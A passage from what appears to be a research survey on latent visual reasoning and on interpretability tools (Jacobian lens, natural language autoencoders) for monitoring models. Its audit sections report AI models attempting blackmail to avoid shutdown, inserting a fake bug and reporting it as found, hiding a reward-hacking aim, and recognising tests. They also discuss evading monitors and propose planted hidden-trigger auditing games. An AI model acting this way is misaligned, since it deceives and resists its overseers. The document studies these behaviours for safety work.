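Viveiros and colleagues then took trained versions of LVR, Monet, LanteRn and a fourth model, ILVR, and replaced their latent states during use with zeros, random noise or vectors from an unrelated picture, or skipped the latent steps altogether. On two benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement that kept its accuracy within two percentage points of normal. LVR's accuracy rose from 68% to 76% on one of the benchmarks when zeros replaced its latent states.

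Some replacements did cause large drops. On the examples from VisCoT, a training dataset for visual reasoning, one version of Monet fell from 76% to 41% when zeros replaced its latent states. But it scored 78% when it skipped the latent steps, so the zeros probably disrupted the model rather than depriving it of useful information. A drop after a replacement is therefore weak evidence that latent states contain reasoning.

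Li, Chen and colleagues similarly found that Monet depended little on its latent states. When they replaced all of these states with one identical vector, accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V-Star and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other tests. They also wrote 30 new questions about the picture regions that mattered for the original questions. Monet answered 76.7% correctly with the picture, but with only its latent states it did worse than models guessing from the text. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Latent Visual Reasoning in Silence*, likewise report little loss on spatial reasoning tests after replacing latent states with noise or removing them.

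Guo and colleagues trained a new model, MVH, to try to make latent states more useful. Its training targets covered both the whole picture and the parts relevant to the question. MVH's latent states varied more between pictures than those of Monet and ILVR, and it had the highest accuracy of the three. Yet across versions of these models, replacing the latent states changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points.

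In a further test, they saved latent states from a run with the picture and inserted them into a run with a blank one. MVH's accuracy was 84.5% with the picture, 22.8% without it, and 27.6% with the inserted states. The states therefore recovered

(27.6 − 22.8) / (84.5 − 22.8) ≈ 7.8%

of the loss, though the number of usable examples was small. When Guo and colleagues exchanged latent states between questions with four options, the models gave the other question's answer in only 5.3% to 12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected by chance.

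The markers seem to matter more than the states between them. Guo and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly with latent steps but not without them. Most versions of MVH and ILVR still answered 78% to 100% of these questions correctly with only the start and end markers. The models also focused on a narrower part of the picture at the latent positions than when writing the answer. Latent steps may therefore help by changing how the model attends to the picture, even if the states store little information about it.

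In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) compared how much latent states and written reasoning affect a model's answer. They recorded responses from four models that alternate between the two, then deleted, exchanged or shuffled either the latent states or the text. In most conditions, changing the text lowered the probability of the recorded answer much more than changing the latent states did. However, text written after a latent step may already contain the information the model took from that step. If the latent states encode a route and the text then reads "go left twice", deleting the latent states will barely affect the answer, even if the model used them to write that text. The experiments by Viveiros and colleagues avoid this problem because the models wrote their answers after the replacement.

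Some results suggest that models use the content of their latent states. *UniVLR* (2026) reports that zeroing its model's latent states lowered accuracy on one test from 58.8% to 53.2%, and that repeating the first latent state lowered it on another from 78.8% to 73.0%. But when Park and colleagues replaced the same model's latent states with states from a blank image, states from another example, or noise, accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points. The two studies used partly different replacements, and Monet's results with zeros show that the type of replacement can matter a great deal. *VideoLVR* (2026), which applies the method to video, also reports that its model benefits from the information in its latent states.

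The same question arises for problems without pictures. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) studied LatentChem, a model that uses latent steps for chemistry. Removing these steps sometimes caused a large drop in performance, but replacing the model's latent states with one fixed set of vectors for every molecule worked just as well as keeping them. Lu, Li and Bian compare the latent states to a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that steers a model much as a written instruction would. A soft prompt can improve answers without any reasoning about the particular molecule.

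### Why a model can learn to ignore its latent states

Luo and colleagues trace the problem to the training. The first stage rewards latent states for resembling the helper image, and the second rewards correct text. Neither requires the text to depend on the latent states. A model can reach a low loss even if

I(y; z | q, v, t) ≈ 0

which means that the latent states *z* provide almost no information about the answer *y* beyond the question *q*, the picture *v* and the earlier text *t*.

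Viveiros and colleagues point to the training data. Most helper images are crops of a picture the model already has, so the latent states add little new information. To test this, they covered the relevant region of the input picture but still computed the latent states from the uncovered crop. After retraining this way, LanteRn scored 75% with the correct latent states and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. A model can thus learn to use latent states when it has no other source for the information.

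A more realistic experiment used shapes like those in the game Tetris. The model received one shape before and after a rotation and had to choose the picture that showed the same rotation of another shape. The helper image demonstrated the rotation. These are the results for LanteRn after training on 4,000 such problems:

| Source of the latent states | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct helper image | 86% |
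| Helper image for another problem | 30% |
| The model itself | 33% |
| None (model trained with pause tokens) | 34% |
| Guessing | 25% |

LanteRn had learned to use good latent states but could not produce them. The 86% shows only that it could read the solution from vectors supplied to it. In the study's four models, the average cosine similarity between latent states for different pictures ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. In every model except Monet, these states were much more alike than the correct ones. The model's latent states also became more alike with each step, partly because errors accumulated.

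### Training models to depend on their latent states

Luo and colleagues' remedy, AnchorSim, compares the model's predictions with those it makes when the visual information and latent states are hidden. Training pushes the two sets of predictions apart, while a slowly updated copy of the model keeps the normal predictions stable. AnchorSim scored an average of 13.5 points higher than the original model across nine benchmarks, and altering its latent states now affected its answers. This sensitivity comes partly from the training itself, which rewards different predictions when the latent states are missing, so it doesn't by itself show that the latent states carry out useful intermediate steps.

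Xiao and colleagues instead reward the model when its latent states resemble the relevant part of the picture more than parts of other pictures. They compared their model, ReaLVR, with LVR on edited photographs, such as one with a mug's color changed. The correct answer changed in 81% to 86% of cases, depending on the type of edit, but LVR changed its answer in only 6% to 13%. The edits barely moved LVR's average latent state, with a cosine distance below 0.0005, compared with 0.13 to 0.34 for ReaLVR. LVR also had the edited picture's ordinary image tokens, so its latent states alone can't explain why it rarely changed its answers.

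ReaLVR averaged 63.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 60.4% for LVR. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the eight latent states that received the most attention from the answer, the probability of the correct answer fell from 0.70 to 0.59. These states therefore affect the answer, but it kept most of its probability when they were replaced.

They also trained a version of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, far larger than the models in most of these experiments. It scored 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than direct answers on three benchmarks. The method can therefore run at that size, but the gain is small, and some of it may come from further training.

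### Removing every other route from the picture

Park and colleagues built a model, CVRR, whose answer can depend on the picture only through its latent states. Qwen2.5-VL-7B first processes the picture and question normally through about three-quarters of its layers. CVRR then repeats one layer several times, updating the states *h* at the question positions while the image states *v* stay fixed:

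h_t = (1 − β) h_{t−1} + β f(h_{t−1}, v)

Here *f* is the repeated layer and β sets the size of each update. Unlike Coconut, CVRR adds no new positions to the sequence. Before the remaining layers produce the answer, it deletes the image states and everything else that depends on the picture, except the final question states.

CVRR scored 81.2% on V-Star. Six earlier latent models, retrained with the same restriction, scored between 35.6% and 39.8%, close to the 35.6% that the original model scored from the question alone. Their latent states evidently could not hold enough information about the image for the models to answer the questions.

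Park and colleagues tested whether the final states carry visual content by swapping them between two pictures that came with the same question but had different answers. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 26.7%. This shows that the states contain picture-specific content, but the result follows almost automatically from the design. Because the question is the same and the picture can affect the answer only through the final state, a model given the second picture's state answers as it would for the second picture. If each question has two possible answers and the correct one differs between the pictures, the expected accuracy is 100% − 73.3% = 26.7%.

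Accuracy on V-Star fell to 75.4% without the repeated steps, and to 69.1% when the layer was repeated without access to the image states. But an ordinary model trained on the same data, with no repeated steps and no restriction, scored 80.6%. CVRR's repeated steps may therefore mostly replace the visual processing that the later layers normally do, rather than add a new kind of reasoning.

### Turning latent steps into words or pictures

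A vocabulary readout can fail completely on latent states. Xiao and colleagues applied the output step of a Gemma 3 version of ReaLVR to 376 latent states from 47 questions. The top token was an opening angle bracket every time, with probability 1.0. That character begins the marker that ends the latent steps, so the readout reflected what usually comes next instead of what the states contained. A linear probe on the same model's latent states identified the type of task with 99.9% accuracy, so the states did contain some information. But the task type may be clear from the question alone, so this result doesn't show that they contained details of the picture.

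Readouts can be more informative in text models. When Hao and colleagues decoded Coconut's first latent step on math problems, the words often matched intermediate values in the calculation. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that latent states were arranged similarly to the hidden states for written steps, as measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), and that a linear map could recover the written steps' states from them. It concludes that latent states are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning. By contrast, *CALR* (2026) reports failing to decode a chain of thought from the continuous latent states of models trained on pictures of written reasoning. The models needed these states, but states from different problems were interchangeable.

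A model can also learn to make its latent steps readable. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a vision-language model both to answer correctly and to translate its latent states into written steps. The training rewards written steps that match a reference solution, so the model could learn to write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the answer.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tests whether text decoded from a model's latent states reflects the reasoning behind its answer. A separate decoder produced the text, which contained every intermediate result in the right order for about half of the questions. When two problems differed in one intermediate value, the decoded text usually contained the new value, and the answer agreed with the decoded reasoning far more often than in the other latent models tested. This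 is better evidence than a readable explanation alone, although the changed question could still have affected the text and the answer separately.

*Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that inserts special tokens into its written reasoning when it refers to part of a picture. A decoder turns the hidden state at each of these tokens into a mask that marks the region on the picture. If the model counts birds, for example, a person can check whether each mask covers a different bird. The report calls this "thinking with visual latents", but the reasoning between the tokens remains in text, and the model does not receive the masks or any features of the marked regions as new input.

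## What reading a model through words can and cannot reveal

People who test AI models for safety often read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can omit something that shaped the answer, and a model that reasons in latent steps, answers directly or moves a robot arm may not write any.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) shows that a model's text can leave out the likely reason for its answer. When the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, it always gave an odd number. When the developer's instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The effect depended on details of the prompt and seemed not to occur on Anthropic's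 public interface, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

Overseers therefore also want to read hidden states. Anthropic researchers have developed two methods that turn these states into words: the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders.

### The workspace claim

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, and that information becomes conscious when many of them can use it at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, proposes that language models have a small set of word-linked states with a similar function. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

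The lens provides one direction vᵢ for each vocabulary entry. Gurnee and colleagues approximate a hidden state *h* with a few of these directions:

h = Σ aᵢ vᵢ + r

Each amount aᵢ is zero or positive, at most about 25 are above zero, and *r* is the remainder. Without the limit of about 25, the sum could reproduce almost any state. The J-space is the set of states that such short sums can produce.

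In their main tests, they exchanged the amounts of two words in the hidden states and checked how the answer changed. These examples come from Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Prompt | Words exchanged | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Think of a sport, then name it | Soccer and rugby | "Soccer" became "Rugby" |
| The number of legs on the animal that spins webs | Spider and ant | 8 became 6 |
| The capital, language and continent of France | France and China | All three answers became those for China |

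The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the exchange altered an intermediate step. On 50 questions of this kind, the exchange produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The France test worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but was less reliable with other subjects. It failed in all 48 cases for number words, perhaps because the model's representation of a small number doesn't match the lens direction for its name.

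The lens selects directions that change output words, so changing those directions should have some effect on the output. A stricter test is whether changing the rest of the hidden state has the same effect. Gurnee and colleagues ran the model on prompts that implied a concept such as China without naming it, and averaged the hidden states to get a direction for that concept without using the lens. They then split this direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts gave the expected answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the remainders. When they also kept later layers from rebuilding the new concept in the J-space, swapping the remainders gave the expected answer in only 6%. For these questions, the unstated concept therefore affects the answer mostly through its J-space part,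 which is linked to words.

Other tasks don't depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether it had to name a famous author in that language or continue the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

In another test, the model continued a text whose lines had a fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readout and swapping number words had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model can therefore use a line's width without representing it in a form the lens can read.

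Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position across a band of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on multiple-choice tests and sentiment judgments was almost unaffected. Math performance dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps. This supports continued monitoring of written reasoning, since the model apparently uses the written steps to do some of the work it would otherwise do in its hidden states.

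The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in hidden states. Variance is not a measure of importance, and many of the features outside the J-space track grammar and formatting. But the line-width test shows that some of the content outside the J-space affects behavior.

### What the Jacobian lens found in audits

In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of responses that described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognized the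 test, though removing the directions for an equal number of unrelated words would show how much of the change came from general disruption.

In a coding session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model switched to this plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text mentioned deception.

Researchers had trained another model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its responses, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model, or when the researchers used the logit lens instead. But the researchers knew which words to look for, and an auditor who didn't would have to notice them in a list that also included "assistant", "bot" and "prompt".

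Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. A well-practiced harmful behavior might bypass it, as the line breaks did, and a plan might have no single-token name. The lens's readouts are also noisy in the early layers.

### Replications and extensions

In an independent test on two small versions of GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at almost every layer. Gurnee and colleagues found the same weakness in Sonnet 4.5 in the original paper, but they consider it acceptable because the lens is meant to reveal intermediate steps.

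At the layer tested in GPT-2, the Jacobian lens also did worse than the logit lens at predicting the following five tokens. This result is harder to reconcile with the Jacobian lens's purpose, because its average includes effects on later positions. However, neither measure tests whether the lens can find an unstated concept such as "spider", and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. In the Gemma 3 example, the Jacobian lens found "spider" earlier than the logit lens, but on only one prompt.

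Longer names cause a clearer failure, as Gong and colleagues showed in experiments with unstated phrases. To handle such names, Gurnee and colleagues developed a "template lens". They had Claude write passages that would naturally continue with each of about 12,700 words, then derived each word's direction from the hidden states at the end of its passages. This lens can find "blackmail" where the original lens gives only "black", and it worked about equally well for names of one to four tokens. However, it needs a word list chosen in advance, and it sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

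### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a hidden state in several sentences. It consists of two language models, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made from copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a description.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector.
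3. Training rewards the verbalizer when this vector is close to the original state, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the remaining error.

If *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, training minimizes

L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the share of variance explained, 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where h̄ is the average state. This share is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average state and 1 if it makes no errors. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

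This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so both models first learn from summaries that another model wrote. Without this initial training, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To check for a hidden code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change only slightly reduced the variance explained, so most of the useful information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

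An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one audit, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. The audit led to a cause that the researchers could verify. They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language.

NLAs can also detect signs that a model recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports such signs on 26% of problems in the coding test SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered hidden states toward "test" and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But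 in the blackmail test, these signs appeared less often in the NLA's output than in the model's own writing, because the researchers sampled only 50 positions in each long response.

In an auditing game, an AI auditor had to discover why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Researchers had given this model the same hidden aim of exploiting biases in its scoring system. Anthropic reports that when the auditor had no access to the training data, using an NLA raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%, so most attempts still failed.

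The descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean history, one named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that true claims recurred at more positions than false ones. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. A researcher can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt itself, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the NLA writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state.

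The choice of layer also affects what an NLA reveals. For the model in the auditing game, an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned the scoring system's biases, while an NLA trained on one two-thirds of the way through did not.

### Whose knowledge a description contains

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can give a correct answer that it did not get from the hidden state. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), for this problem. LIT trains a model to answer questions about hidden states.

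Earlier studies tested methods such as LIT and Patchscopes with questions like what currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the original text and the question, but no hidden state. It answered 64% correctly on average, the same as LIT and more than Patchscopes, which averaged 38%. A good score on this test therefore does not show that a method reveals anything beyond the input.

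They then invented people with made-up attributes, such as a favorite food, and trained only one of the two models on them:

| Model that knows the invented people | LIT gives the invented attribute | Patchscopes gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under study | 0% | 0% |
| Only the verbalizer | 12% to 45% | 24% to 50% |

The ranges cover six kinds of attribute. In the second row, the model under study had never learned the attributes, so they must have come from the verbalizer. Each attribute had at most ten options, so some matches probably happened by chance, but the verbalizer had learned the options only from its own training.

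The zeros are weaker evidence because the hidden states may have contained little information about the attributes. In a related experiment, a linear probe trained on such states recovered only 18% to 38% of the attributes.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, whose training more strongly rewards describing the state because the reconstructor receives only the description. But repeating the input also helps reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on their tests of whether descriptions are informative.

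In the auditing game, the model under investigation had learned about the scoring biases from invented documents, and the verbalizer started as a copy of that model. A description that mentions these biases may therefore come from the verbalizer's own memory. The description still helps an auditor, because the model learned from the same documents, but it does not show that the model was using this knowledge at that moment.

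### Word readouts on images, sound and actions

The studies that introduced the Jacobian lens and NLAs report experiments on text only. Gurnee and colleagues include an "image of a face", but it is drawn with typed characters. The NLAs were trained on hidden states at text positions. The small lamp test on LLaVA did apply the Jacobian lens to image tokens, but only in one model. Earlier findings suggest several ways these methods could mislead on inputs other than text.

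The reference vectors may not fit the states being read, as the logit lens's low scores on image tokens showed. The Jacobian lens averages over text prompts, and an NLA's reconstructor learned only from text states. An inspector should check that the tool can recover known content from the same kind of position before treating the absence of a worrying word as reassuring.

Some content has no short name. Probes recovered distances in a scene as numbers, and models learned to match shapes and faces that a word readout described in little detail. An NLA could describe an unfamiliar shape in a sentence, but perhaps not well enough to distinguish it from a similar one.

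The relevant words may also appear at only a few positions, such as 5 of the 34 in the recording about the Kennedy assassination. A monitor that checked five positions at random would miss all of them 43% of the time. Checking every position would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

A word that can be read out of a model may have no effect on its answer, as with the numbers at background patches in the picture of apples. A word such as "fake" in a readout is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove intent.

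The most serious error for safety is overlooking content that the model uses but the readout omits. The words that the logit lens recovered from Ultravox were not enough to reproduce its judgments of reviews. In the robot model π0.5, strengthening a single unlabeled feature made the arm lift a bowl higher. An inspector who read only word lists would not have foreseen either result.

### How much the remedies help

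Comparing states with words in whole sentences solves only part of the reference problem, because the closest match may still be poor. An NLA trained on image and audio positions would help here, because its reconstruction error measures how much of the state the description misses. If its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance at text positions but only 20% at image positions, an inspector would know to distrust the image descriptions. Even if that percentage were high, a description could leave out a small detail that affects the model's behavior.

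Probes can detect a distance or a tone of voice without putting it into words, but only if a researcher already suspects it matters. Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody thought to look for, though they did not reliably help the auditor in the auditing game.

Two controls can show where a description of a hidden state comes from. The first is to replace the picture or recording while keeping the question fixed, which shows whether the description depends on the input, as it did for sounds in Qwen3-Omni. The second is to give the describing model the picture but no hidden state, which would show whether it needs the state. A description that passes only the first control may be accurate, but the describing model could have produced it from the picture alone.

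Only an intervention can show that the model uses the content, but the result can be misleading if the intervention disrupts the model, as replacing Monet's latent states with zeros probably did. In a useful intervention, researchers therefore change one property, compare the effect with that of an equally large unrelated change, and predict a specific new answer.

Developers can train models to be more readable, but Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's results suggest that such training may mainly change the readout. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, however, the new readable content did affect behavior. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks and trained it to write reflections on ethical principles. Later, without any interruption, its average dishonesty score on a test about invented software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 is fully dishonest. Words such as "ethical" and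 "truth" became more prominent in the readout, and removing the directions for those words brought the score back to 0.22.

Training directly against a monitor would be riskier. If developers penalized a model whenever "fake" appeared in its readout, the model could learn to represent the same idea in a form that the monitor misses. A test that isn't used in training could help detect this.

### A test with a hidden visual rule

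Auditing games measure whether a tool can find something researchers have planted. The hidden aim in the game above was easy to express in words, but a similar game could use a visual rule that has no short name.

Researchers could train 60 copies of a vision-language model to approve or reject photographs of packages. All of them would learn to reject damaged packages, with these differences:

| Copies | Mark on the package label | Effect of the mark |
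|---|---|---|
| 20 | A red triangle | The model approves the package even if it is damaged |
| 20 | An irregular shape without a name | The same |
| 20 | Either kind of mark | None |

The nameless shape would vary between copies, so the result would not depend on any one shape. The researchers would first confirm that each planted rule works. Adding the mark to a photograph of a damaged package should change the answer, and so should copying the hidden states from the marked patches into a run without the mark. These changes would show that the model represents and uses the mark.

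Auditors would not know which copies had a hidden rule. Each would get one tool, the same pictures and the same amount of time. They would decide whether the copy had a rule and, if so, outline the part of the picture that triggered it. Outlining it would let an auditor succeed without a name for the shape. Another group would get only the pictures and the model's answers, to show how much the tools add.

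Suppose auditors using the Jacobian lens report a rule and outline the right area in 15 of the 20 copies with a triangle and in 6 of the 20 with a nameless shape. They also outline the mark in 5 of the 20 copies that have no rule. The tool would be useful for the triangle (75% compared with 25% false alarms) and nearly useless for the nameless shape (30% compared with 25%). Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a tool that misses 14% of such rules would still find all 20 about one time in twenty.

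A probe would need a separate comparison because it requires labeled examples of the mark. That comparison would show whether someone who already suspected the mark could detect it. The same design could use a rising tone of voice in speech or a particular arm position in a robot in place of the mark. A planted rule may be easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training, so good results would not guarantee success in practice.

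### Where the workspace claim may not apply

Evidence from text supports monitoring a model's deliberate reasoning by reading the model through words. Swapping an unstated concept in the J-space for another often redirected the answer, and removing the J-space hurt performance most on multi-step questions. A harmful plan that combined several facts in a new situation would probably need the same kind of processing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model's layers exchange intermediate results in a form close to words because the model can act only by producing words, which makes that form convenient.

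This may also apply to a multimodal model that answers in text. A word readout may miss much of what the image tokens contain, but the text positions have to take in whatever information the answer needs. If the model then reasons about that information in several steps, the J-space may reveal more at the text positions than at the image tokens. Nobody has yet repeated the main workspace tests on questions about pictures.

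We can be less confident about perception and control. A model can respond to the width of a line without representing it as a number word, and it might likewise respond to a detail in a picture without representing it in words. The argument from verbal output does not apply to a robot's action network, which produces movements. Gurnee and colleagues predict that image-generating models could develop a visual part of the workspace. Two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, keep image and text states apart, but Serra and colleagues did not test whether the image states serve as steps in reasoning.

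Latent reasoning may or may not be readable through words. Word readouts were often informative for Coconut's latent steps on math problems but useless for ReaLVR's. Many current visual models barely depend on their latent states, which limits the immediate risk from unreadable reasoning, but designs such as Park and colleagues' CVRR force the answer to depend on those states.
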